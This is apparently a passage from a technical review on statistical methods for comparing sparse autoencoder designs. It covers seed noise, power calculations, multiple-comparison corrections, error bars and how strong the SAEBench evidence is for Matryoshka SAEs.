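Suppose a researcher scores two trained SAEs once each. If both evaluations have the same standard deviation σ and independent errors, the difference between the scores has a variance of 2σ². When the SAEs are equally good, the size of that difference is below 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, in 95 per cent of cases.

Nobody knows σ exactly, though. Chanin estimated it from five evaluations of each SAE, and an estimate s from five numbers can easily be too small. The t distribution allows for this. With four degrees of freedom, its critical value is 2.776 instead of 1.96, so the minimum reliable difference is

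$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The table applies this to the wider Gemma Scope SAE. The last column gives the difference between the wider SAE's average score and the narrower one's.

| Metric | s | Minimum reliable difference | Gap to the 16k SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
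| SCR, N = 10 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.049 |

If each SAE were evaluated once, gaps of this size would count as reliable on three of the seven metrics. For TPP at N = 10, where the wider SAE averages 0.025, another SAE would have to score at least 0.064 for the difference to count as reliable.

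An observed gap below the threshold is not evidence that two SAEs are equal. Even if the true gap were 3.93σ, a single comparison would detect it only slightly more than half the time, because noise lowers the observed gap about as often as it raises it. The true gap must be about 5.3σ for a single comparison to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

These thresholds cover only reseed noise, so they can't support a claim about designs. If training-seed noise is as large as reseed noise, two equally good designs trained once each will differ by more than 3.93 s in 12 per cent of comparisons instead of 5 per cent. The false-alarm rate rises to 28 per cent if training-seed noise is twice as large as reseed noise, and to 43 per cent if it is three times as large.

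Chanin calls sparse probing and some other metrics reliable from a single seed for "almost any plausible comparison". That can only apply to comparisons between SAEs that are already trained, because the best variant on sparse probing at k = 1 changed with every training seed.

### Averaging over several seeds

Averaging S scores for each SAE divides the variance of the difference by S. The minimum reliable difference becomes

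$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

For three seeds this is 2.776 × √(2/3) × s, or 2.27 s, and for five seeds it is 2.306 × √(2/5) × s, or 1.46 s. Chanin's paper gives the same formula but states the results as roughly 1.6 s and 1.0 s. Those figures equal t × s/√S, so they seem to be missing the factor √2. Anyone who used them would find a false difference between two equally good SAEs about 12 per cent of the time with three seeds and 15 per cent with five.

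Using 2S − 2 degrees of freedom also requires estimating s from the runs under comparison, pooled over both SAEs. A researcher who reuses a published s based on five evaluations has only four degrees of freedom, however many new runs they average. With five seeds per SAE, the threshold is then 1.76 s.

In Chanin's data on the two Gemma Scope SAEs, the gaps on sae-probes at k = 5, sparse probing at k = 1 and SCR at N = 500 are significant with all five evaluation runs on each SAE, but none of them would be with one run each. The gap on TPP at N = 10 is not significant even with all five runs.

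The formula also works for training seeds if s is the standard deviation between separately trained SAEs. Other fields often use simpler rules. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), which models the shapes of droplets, trains every model from three seeds and calls a difference significant if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With three seeds, this rule is slightly too lenient, with a false alarm rate of about 7 per cent. It doesn't work for other numbers of seeds, because the threshold should be 4.30 s with two seeds and only 0.94 s with ten.

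### The chance of detecting a real difference

The minimum reliable difference limits false alarms. It doesn't ensure that a test will find a difference that exists, and the probability that it will is the test's power. The usual target is 80 per cent power with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If δ is the true gap and σ the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs per variant is approximately

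$$n \approx 2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here 1.960 is the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.842 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. Their sum is how many standard errors the true gap must be from zero. The 2 is there because both variants are noisy.

The formula assumes σ is known, so it gives slightly too few seeds for small samples. The numbers below come from the exact calculation. The compute estimates for Gemma-2-2B assume Chanin's three hours of H100 time to train an SAE on 300 million tokens, plus half an hour for one evaluation. The estimates for artificial data use the 15 to 20 minutes of training per SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

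| True gap | Runs per variant | Two variants on Gemma-2-2B | Two variants on artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 6 | 42 hours | 3 to 4 hours |
| 1σ | 17 | 119 hours | 9 to 11 hours |
| 0.5σ | 64 | 448 hours | 32 to 43 hours |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares game-playing agents with and without a memory. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the agents learn the task takes 93 seeds, and detecting 5 points takes 369. These numbers are high partly because each run counts only as a success or a failure. Comparing final scores takes far fewer seeds, which is a good reason to compare SAE designs by their average scores rather than by the number of seeds on which each one wins.

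Most papers have a fixed budget, so it is also useful to turn the question round and ask what a given number of seeds can detect:

| Seeds per variant | Minimum reliable difference | Gap detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a gap of 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 s | 5.7σ | 10% |
| 3 | 2.27 s | 3.1σ | 16% |
| 5 | 1.46 s | 2.0σ | 29% |
| 10 | 0.94 s | 1.3σ | 56% |
| 20 | 0.64 s | 0.9σ | 87% |

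Three seeds are therefore enough to detect only large effects. If two designs differ by one standard deviation, a comparison with three seeds each will miss the difference about five times in six. When it does detect the difference, the observed gap usually has to be more than twice the true one to pass the threshold, so the published improvement will be exaggerated.

In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineers and computer scientists, Krishnamachari (2026) gives ten seeds as a practical minimum and calls thirty comfortable. These are general rules of thumb, and whether they are enough for SAEs depends on σ and δ. Where runs take little compute, the numbers can be much higher. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had language models play short economic games against each other and calculated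 which pairs of models they could tell apart with a given number of seeds. They ran 300 seeds, and the share of detectable pairs levelled off at around 150 in all five games.

### Training runs and evaluation runs

A researcher with a fixed amount of computing time can train more SAEs or evaluate each SAE more often. Let σ_train be the standard deviation between training runs, including checkpoint noise, since each run ends at a checkpoint of its own. Let σ_eval be the reseed noise. With S training runs and m evaluations of each, the average score of a variant has the variance

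$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{S\,m}$$

More evaluations reduce only the second term, but an evaluation usually takes much less time than a training run. If a training run costs c_train and an evaluation c_eval, the total cost is S(c_train + m·c_eval). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

$$\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{m}\right)\left(c_{\text{train}} + m\,c_{\text{eval}}\right)$$

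Multiplying this out gives two terms that don't depend on m, one that grows with m and one that shrinks with it. The sum is smallest when the last two are equal, which happens at

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{eval}}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}$$

If training takes three hours and an evaluation takes half an hour, the square root is √6, or about 2.4. If the two kinds of noise are equally large, two evaluations per SAE are best. If training-seed noise is at least twice as large as reseed noise, one is enough.

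We now need an absolute value for σ_train. Such values are hard to find, but Chanin's variance shares allow a rough estimate for sparse probing at k = 1. The variance between training seeds was about 2.8 times the variance between checkpoints of one run. The checkpoint variance includes evaluation noise if that noise differs from one checkpoint to the next, so σ_train should be at least √2.8, or about 1.7, times reseed noise. Reseed noise is typically 0.007 on the two Gemma Scope SAEs, so σ_train would be about 0.012.

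This is an assumed value and not a measurement. It combines noise from JumpReLU SAEs with shares from Matryoshka SAEs, and those shares rest on three seeds per variant. It is good enough to work an example. Suppose a researcher wants 80 per cent power to detect a gap of 0.010 between two variants:

| Evaluations per SAE | Standard deviation of one SAE's average | SAEs per variant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
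| 1 | 0.0139 | 32 | 224 hours |
| 2 | 0.0130 | 28 | 224 hours |
| 5 | 0.0124 | 26 | 286 hours |
| 10 | 0.0122 | 25 | 400 hours |

Evaluating each SAE once or twice takes the same total time, as we would expect from an m* of 1.4. Further evaluations add little, since even with an unlimited number the researcher would still need 24 SAEs per variant. A gap of 0.020 is much easier to detect. It requires nine SAEs per variant, each evaluated once, and takes 63 hours in total.

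On the same assumptions, three seeds per variant would detect a gap of about 0.043 with 80 per cent power, and five would detect a gap of 0.028. The two Gemma Scope SAEs differ by only 0.034, even though one is four times as wide as the other.

The best number of evaluations depends on how long training takes. Chanin took about 12 hours to train an SAE on 1.5 billion tokens, which raises the square root from 2.4 to 4.9, so three evaluations per SAE would be about right for sparse probing. Training on artificial data takes less time than a half-hour evaluation would, so a second evaluation makes sense only if reseed noise is nearly twice as large as training-seed noise.

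Researchers can also make a mistake after the runs are finished by counting evaluations as training runs. Three SAEs evaluated five times each produce 15 scores. With the standard deviations assumed above, the average of those scores has a true standard error of 0.0072, but treating them as 15 independent results typically gives about 0.0032. Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of someone who observes a million data packets in a single simulation run and reports a sample size of a million.

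The remedy is to average each SAE's scores before running the test on the averages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning in language models, similarly averages over the checkpoints of each training seed before comparing seeds. It notes that 200 evaluation questions don't count as 200 training seeds. Likewise, the 1,000 latents in an automated interpretation score and the 35 tasks in sparse probing don't count as separate SAE seeds.

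More seeds also can't make up for a narrow set of tasks. *Memory or a Clock?* tests its agents on a fixed panel of maps and concludes that claims about other maps need more maps, not more seeds. A researcher with 50 seeds per variant could be sure that one design is better on SAEBench's biographies and product reviews and still not know whether it is better on legal texts.

### Pairing runs by seed

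When two variants share their training seeds, any luck that a seed brings to both cancels if we subtract one score from the other. With a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the standard deviation of the differences is

$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

A paired t-test uses only these differences. It needs about 7.85 × (σ_d/δ)² pairs for 80 per cent power; Krishnamachari rounds the 7.85 to 8. If the true gap is 1σ and the correlation is 0.5, ten pairs are enough, compared with 17 runs per variant without pairing.

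However, a paired test on S seeds has only S − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with 2S − 2 for an unpaired test, which makes it much stricter when S is small. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares training methods for image classifiers on three shared seeds, so it uses a critical value of 4.303, against 2.776 for an unpaired test. With three seeds, pairing lowers the minimum reliable difference only if ρ is above about 0.58. This threshold falls to 0.31 with five seeds and 0.14 with ten.

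Nobody has published such correlations for SAE variants. There is some reason to expect them to be positive, since SAEs that share initial weights tend to learn more similar features, and the RAVEL isolation scores in Chanin's three-seed experiment hinted that the same seeds may favor different variants. Pairing is likely to help most when two variants differ in one hyperparameter, and least when they differ in width or activation function, because the same initial weights may then lead to quite different results.

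Using the same seed number doesn't guarantee that two runs share their randomness. Krishnamachari warns that if two methods draw from one random generator, they will stop getting matching random numbers as soon as one draws more than the other. Chanin's Matryoshka variants could have this problem because they draw different numbers of group sizes at each step. If the group sizes and the data order came from the same generator, the two variants would train on different data soon after the start. The safe method is to use separate generators for the initial weights, the data order and any random choices within the design.

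The researcher should decide on a paired or unpaired test before seeing the scores. Three pairs are far too few to estimate ρ, and choosing whichever test gives the smaller p-value raises the false alarm rate.

### Choosing the test

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked out much of this procedure for deep reinforcement learning, where scores vary a great deal between runs. Their first example compares two sets of runs of the same algorithm with the same settings, using five seeds per set, on a simulated running task. The two sets still differ significantly, with a p-value of 0.031.

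A false positive should occur once in 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level, but the wrong test can make it more frequent. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and counted how often a test found a difference. With five runs per group, the false positive rate was slightly more than 5 per cent for Welch's t-test and about 10 per cent for a bootstrap test.

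Welch's test divides the gap by its standard error without assuming that both variants are equally noisy:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/S + s_2^2/S}}$$

Welch's test has fewer than 2S − 2 degrees of freedom when the two standard deviations differ. This adjustment protects against unequal standard deviations, and the test loses very little power when they are equal. In the simulations of *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), Welch's test had at most 2.7 percentage points less power than the pooled test with five runs per method.

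The bootstrap resamples the observed scores with replacement and uses the spread of the resampled averages as the margin of error. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but a handful of scores rarely includes the extremes, and resampling can't produce values that weren't observed. For normally distributed scores, a rough calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 12 per cent with five seeds and 18 per cent with three.

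Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 seeds. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap by default but prefers the t distribution with fewer than eight. They disagree about 8 to 19 seeds, but few SAE papers use that many. For three or five seeds, both recommend a t-test.

Sign tests and permutation tests also avoid assuming normality, but the number of seeds limits the smallest p-value they can give. If one variant wins on all three shared seeds, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/2³, or 0.25, no matter how large the gaps are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a paired permutation test, which has the same limit. Both tests need at least six shared seeds to get a p-value below 0.05. An unpaired permutation test needs at least four seeds per variant.

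None of these tests works well when scores fall into two clusters, as the reinforcement-learning scores seemed to. SAE scores can follow a similar pattern when an occasional run diverges, as a Gated SAE did in Delisle and Tan's experiments. If one run in ten fails, five seeds will show no failures 59 per cent of the time. When a run does fail, it inflates the standard deviation so much that a t-test will hardly ever find a difference.

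To compensate for such problems, Colas and colleagues suggest a significance level stricter than 5 per cent. At the 1 per cent level, the factor 15.7 in the formula for the number of runs becomes 23.4, so achieving the same power takes about 50 per cent more runs.

### From a pilot to a final comparison

A comparison should start with a pilot, because the number of seeds depends on σ and there is hardly any published value to borrow. Unfortunately, a small pilot gives a poor estimate. Colas and colleagues show how much this matters for a true gap of 0.9σ. A researcher who knew σ would choose 17 runs per algorithm, but one whose five-run pilot happened to underestimate it by 40 per cent would choose seven. Seven runs would give a power of only about 48 per cent instead of 80. (Their figures match a one-sided test. A two-sided test would need 21 runs.)

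They recommend at least 20 runs per algorithm in the pilot. For two SAE variants on Gemma-2-2B, that would take 120 hours of training before the real comparison began. A faster alternative is to run a smaller pilot and plan for more noise than it shows. Five seeds for each of two variants give eight degrees of freedom, so the true σ is below 1.32 times s with 80 per cent confidence. Three seeds for each of four variants give the same precision, if all four are equally noisy.

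The smallest gap worth detecting should depend on the purpose of the comparison. In their main example, Colas and colleagues use the gap observed in their pilot as the target, but that estimate is noisy, and overestimating the gap leads to too few runs. For sparse probing at k = 5, a better reference point is the 0.114 by which the 16k Gemma Scope SAE outscored its random copy. A researcher might decide that a difference of less than a tenth of this, or about 0.011, isn't worth pursuing.

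Suppose the pilot for sparse probing at k = 1 has two variants with five seeds each and gives s = 0.014, and the researcher wants to detect a gap of 0.020. Using s = 0.014 directly gives nine SAEs per variant. Using 1.32 × 0.014, or 0.0185, gives 15 per variant. Those 30 SAEs take 105 hours if each is evaluated once. The ten SAEs from the pilot can usually count towards the total if the researcher has used them only to estimate the noise and has not looked at which variant is ahead.

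Before the remaining runs start, the researcher should write down the metric, its value of k or N, the checkpoint, the test and the number of seeds. Adding seeds until the result becomes significant makes false alarms more likely. For example, testing five times at equal intervals as the data come in raises the false alarm rate from 5 to about 14 per cent.

Krishnamachari adds that rules for excluding runs must be fixed in advance and not depend on the outcome. For example, a rule can exclude runs whose training loss becomes infinite, but not runs with unusually low SCR scores. The paper should report how many runs the rule removed, because a design that fails in one run out of ten has a serious drawback even if the other nine score well.

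If a researcher can't run 15 seeds per variant, the experiment may still be worth doing, but its low power limits what they can conclude. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.014, there could be a true gap of 0.03 or more in either direction even if the experiment finds no difference.

Showing that two designs are equally good requires a different test. A researcher who wants to claim, for example, that a faster training method does no harm fixes a margin in advance, say 0.020, and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.020 and +0.020. The standard procedure uses a 90 per cent interval, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. If the designs really are equal, 80 per cent power requires about 17 × (σ/margin)² runs per variant, plus one for the small-sample correction. That means 18 runs for a margin of one standard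 deviation and about 70 for a margin of half a standard deviation. A claim of "no difference" therefore needs slightly more seeds than a claim of improvement.

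## Ranking architectures and reporting the uncertainty

Few published comparisons of SAE designs use as many seeds as these calculations require. Readers usually have to judge a ranking from one to five training runs per design, often with error bars that mean different things in different papers.

### How many seeds papers report

| Comparison | Training seeds per setting | Spread shown |
|---|---|---|
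| Karvonen and colleagues, seven designs | About 1 | None across seeds |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, five designs on artificial data | 5 | Standard deviation |
| Chanin, BatchTopK and Matryoshka | 1 | None across seeds |
| Chanin, four Matryoshka variants | 3 | Lowest to highest score |
| van der Ben and colleagues, three designs on each language model | 1 | 95% intervals for reliability across latents |
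| Ghosh and colleagues, four designs | 1 | p-values across settings |

Longer runs mostly get fewer seeds. SAEs on artificial data, which train within minutes, get five. Chanin's three-hour Matryoshka runs get three, and the 12-hour runs get one. Chanin says that more seeds would have been too expensive for the long runs, and that repeating them with several seeds would be useful.

A paper can also report confidence intervals without measuring training-seed noise. Van der Ben and colleagues never retrained the SAE they tested, so their intervals describe how consistently their pipeline scores that SAE's latents. Their appendix on SAE evaluation groups the known influences on explanation scores under three headings: the SAE and language model, the choice of example texts, and the models that write and score the descriptions. It doesn't list the training seed, although the introduction mentions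 that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

The same review cites a finding that larger dictionaries get lower explanation scores, but Karvonen and colleagues found that these scores generally rise with dictionary size in every design they tested. The pipelines and SAEs differ, so both results could be correct, but a reader can't combine them into one ranking.

### What an error bar shows

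Suppose a researcher trains variant A from five seeds and gets scores of 0.700, 0.710, 0.720, 0.730 and 0.740. The mean is 0.720 and the standard deviation s is 0.0158. The researcher could draw any of four bands around that mean. The last three columns give each band's average width for normally distributed scores, as a multiple of the true standard deviation σ:

| Band | Variant A | 3 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
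|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | 0.700 to 0.740 | 1.7σ | 2.3σ | 3.7σ |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 0.704 to 0.736 | 1.8σ | 1.9σ | 2.0σ |
| Mean ± standard error | 0.713 to 0.727 | 1.0σ | 0.8σ | 0.4σ |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.700 to 0.740 | 4.4σ | 2.3σ | 0.9σ |

The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ, so its band stays about the same width as the number of seeds grows. The standard error, s/√5 here, measures the uncertainty of the mean. With five seeds, a band of one standard error either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only 63% of the time. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.776 standard errors either side, where 2.776 is the critical value of the t distribution for five seeds.

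With five seeds, the minimum-to-maximum band is about as wide as the confidence interval. With three seeds, the band is much narrower than the interval, and it misses the true mean a quarter of the time if scores are equally likely to fall above or below that mean. The band also tends to widen as seeds are added, so results from 20 seeds would look noisier than results from three.

Now suppose variant B's five scores are each 0.025 higher. Its confidence interval runs from 0.725 to 0.765 and overlaps A's. Many readers would call this a tie, but the interval for the difference is

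$$0.025 \pm 2.306 \times 0.0158 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}$$

or 0.002 to 0.048, which excludes zero. The overlap misleads because the two means are unlikely to err by large amounts in opposite directions at once. For the separate intervals not to overlap, the gap would have to exceed 2.48 s, whereas the ordinary test requires 1.46 s. Insisting on separate intervals amounts to testing at a level of about 0.4 per cent instead of 5.

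With five training seeds each, the standard-error bars of two equally good variants fail to overlap about one time in five, which can make the variants look different. A caption therefore has to specify what the error bars show and the number of seeds. A comparison should also report the difference between the variants with its own confidence interval, such as "0.025 (95% CI 0.002 to 0.048, five training seeds each)". If the variants share seeds and the researcher planned a paired test, the interval comes from the five per-seed differences instead.

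Chanin plots the four Matryoshka variants with bands that run from the lowest to the highest of three seeds, and concludes in the caption that only the reconstruction metrics clearly separate the variants. But the analysis of variance on the same runs found a difference in sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5. Non-overlapping bands would also be weak evidence of a difference, because two equally good variants with three seeds each have a 10 per cent chance of producing them.

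### Comparing at several values of L0

Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs over L0 values between 20 and 200 because many scores depend strongly on L0. Comparing designs at matched sparsity prevents one from seeming better only because its SAE has more active latents.

Matching L0 takes some care, because a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE has no setting that fixes it directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a controller that adjusts the sparsity penalty during training until the SAE reaches its target L0. Karvonen and colleagues instead average all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 in their plot of the effect of width. They warn against using this plot to rank designs, because the designs have different mixtures of L0 values within that range.

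They also say the sweep ensures that "improvements are genuine rather than statistical noise". This is partly true. If two designs are equally good and the results at six levels are independent, the probability that one of them wins at all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. The probability that one wins at five or more is 0.22, so that result is much weaker evidence. The sweep can also create spurious findings, because a researcher who tests each level separately and reports any significant gap has a 26 per cent chance of a false positive.

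The levels may not be independent, however. If every SAE of a design starts from the same weights and sees the same data in the same order, a seed that suits one design at an L0 of 40 may well suit it at 60. Testing all the SAEs on the same texts adds another shared error. We can write the observed gap at level l as

$$d_l = \delta + u + e_l$$

where δ is the true gap, u is luck shared by all levels and e_l is luck at that level alone. If u and e_l are normally distributed and equally variable, the gaps at any two levels have a correlation of 0.5. For equally good designs, the probability of a clean sweep is then 2/7, or 0.29, more than nine times as high as with independent levels.

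The average gap suffers in the same way. With a correlation of r between levels, six levels give as much information as

$$\frac{6}{1 + 5r}$$

independent ones, which is 1.7 when r is 0.5. Nobody has published r for SAE designs, and a sweep with one seed can't reveal it, because u moves the whole curve up or down and looks exactly like a real advantage. Only retraining can separate the two.

The researcher can avoid most of the problem without extra training by giving each level of the sweep its own seed, data order and evaluation seed, which both designs share at that level. The six gaps are then independent apart from the benchmark's fixed set of tasks, so the researcher can apply a paired t-test to them. The average gap is significant if it exceeds 1.05 times the standard deviation of the six gaps. This tests the average advantage over the chosen range of L0, which the researcher should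 fix beforehand. It doesn't establish which design is better at a specific L0, such as 60.

### Seven designs and 21 pairs

Comparing seven designs, as SAEBench does, means comparing 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and a researcher tested each pair at the 5 per cent level, about one pair would come out significant on average. The probability of at least one false difference is about 44 per cent. (It would be 66 per cent if the pairs were independent, but each design takes part in six of them.)

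Picking the winner also exaggerates its score. If seven equally good designs are run once each, the highest score will on average be 1.35σ above the true mean. With the σ of 0.014 assumed earlier for sparse probing at k = 1, the winner would beat the average design by 0.019 through luck alone. Averaging five seeds per design reduces this lead to 0.008.

Hyperparameter tuning has the same effect. The best score among 20 equally good settings will on average be 1.87σ above the mean, so a new design tuned over 20 settings will look better than a baseline that got only one. Both should get the same amount of tuning, and the best setting for each should then be retrained from new seeds. Only the new scores should go into the comparison, because they weren't used to choose the settings.

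Tukey's test is a standard correction for comparing all pairs. It asks how far apart the best and worst of several equally good designs would be by chance, and uses that distance as the threshold for every pair:

$$|\Delta|^* = q \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{S}}$$

Here S is the number of seeds per design, s is the standard deviation between runs pooled over all designs, and q comes from a published table. For seven designs the thresholds are:

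| Seeds per design | One comparison planned in advance | All 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 s | 2.79 s |
| 5 | 1.30 s | 2.01 s |
| 10 | 0.89 s | 1.36 s |

(The thresholds for a single comparison are lower than those for two designs alone, because seven designs give a better estimate of s. This assumes they are all about equally noisy.)

A researcher who proposes one new design needs only six comparisons, one with each baseline. Holm's method suits this case and works with any test, including Welch's. The researcher sorts the six p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. With p-values of 0.002, 0.006, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400, the first three pass. The fourth fails because 0.020 is above 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, so the researcher can claim a win over three baselines.

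After such a correction, several designs will often be tied, and a table that numbers them from 1 to 7 hides this. One alternative is to give each design a range of possible ranks. Suppose the researcher uses five seeds and s is 0.014, which makes Tukey's threshold 0.028:

| Design | Mean score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.770 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 0.764 | 1 to 5 |
| C | 0.750 | 1 to 6 |
| D | 0.741 | 2 to 6 |
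| E | 0.739 | 2 to 6 |
| F | 0.730 | 3 to 6 |
| G | 0.700 | 7 |

A's range ends at 3 because A is significantly better than four designs. F's range starts at 3 because two designs are significantly better than F. The ranges overlap, and the designs can't be sorted into separate groups of ties, because A is tied with C and C with F, but A is better than F. In summary, A, B and C could each be the best, and G is the worst.

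None of this corrects for the number of metrics. With eight metrics, the 21 pairs become 168 comparisons. The easiest solution is to name one primary metric before training and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Whether the metrics agree

Leading on several metrics would be stronger evidence for a design than leading on one if the metrics measured the same kind of quality. Chanin tested whether they do by comparing how different metrics rank the same four SAEs, excluding metrics with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. The rank correlation averaged +0.44 over all pairs of the 30 remaining metrics for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differ greatly, and +0.08 over 17 metrics for the four similar Matryoshka variants.

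These figures are rough because each panel has only four SAEs. Seventeen unrelated rankings would reach an average of +0.08 or more about 8 per cent of the time, so the second panel provides no good evidence of agreement. Two random orderings of four SAEs have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5 per cent of the time, so the correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10, which Chanin presents as a striking contradiction within one family, could easily be due to chance.

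The +0.44 probably overstates the agreement between independent measures. Many of the 30 metrics are versions of one another, such as SCR at different values of N. Also, half the SAEs have k = 50 and the others have k = 100, so metrics that rise with L0 will tend to agree whichever design is better.

Luck in training can't easily explain the disagreement in the second panel, because every metric scored the same trained SAEs. If one SAE had turned out better overall, by luck or by design, most metrics should have ranked it higher.

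Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into a single score, since the weights would be arbitrary and some metrics are noisier than others. Counting how many metrics a design wins has the same drawback, because it weights every metric equally and may count one property twice when related metrics such as SCR and TPP are both included.

### How strong is the case for Matryoshka SAEs?

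Matryoshka SAEs come first for concept detection and disentanglement in the best-known ranking from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues, two of whom also helped to introduce Matryoshka SAEs, report that these SAEs do best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL), especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. Absorption and sparse probing measure concept detection, so the claim about disentanglement rests on the other three.

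The largest of the three gaps is on SCR, where the lead of 30 to 40 per cent is far too large to be evaluation noise. Retraining might add more noise, however. In Chanin's three-seed experiment, the variance of SCR at N = 20 was four times as large between seeds as between checkpoints. If checkpoint noise is at least as large as the reseed noise of 0.011 on the narrower Gemma Scope SAE, training-seed noise would be about 0.022, and the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.035. At a score of 0.36, a lead of 30 to 40 per cent is 0.11 to 0.14, or three to four times that standard deviation. This is a rough estimate, but a lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance if it recurs at several values of L0.

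Chanin advises against using SCR at all because of its failures on artificial data. SCR's correlation with the truth is positive up to N = 20, the setting behind SAEBench's main results, and negative from N = 50. The SCR lead is therefore probably a real difference between the designs, but it isn't yet secure evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better.

TPP adds little, since it fails similar checks and favours SAEs with an L0 above 400. RAVEL is the most credible of the three because it detects a shuffled decoder and its disentangle score has little reseed noise. But in the three-seed experiment, training seeds accounted for about as much of RAVEL's variance as the variants did. SAEBench has about one run per setting, so the Matryoshka lead on RAVEL needs to be replicated before anyone can rely on it.

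For concept detection, absorption is much stronger evidence than sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs again lead by 30 to 40 per cent, and their absorption worsens much less with width than that of the other designs. However, no one has published seed noise for this metric, and it tests for one specific fault. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range. At k = 1, the highest scores come from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200.

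The best evidence from repeated runs is the Matryoshka architecture's lead on artificial data, which was far larger than the spread between five seeds except at low L0. The data could have favoured this architecture because they contain many hierarchical features, which it is designed to handle, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the lead persisted when they changed the depth of the hierarchy.

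Short summaries tend to omit that Matryoshka SAEs often aren't the best above an L0 of 200, and that they have no advantage on SCR on Pythia-160M.

A fairly small experiment could test the disentanglement claim. A researcher would train a Matryoshka and a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B at each of six L0 values, with a new seed for each value, and name RAVEL's disentangle score as the primary metric. At 300 million tokens per SAE, the 12 runs would take about 36 hours on an H100, and scoring them would take another four to eight. If the score gaps between the two architectures are independent across L0 values, the test would have about 80 per cent power to detect an average lead of twice the standard deviation between training runs.
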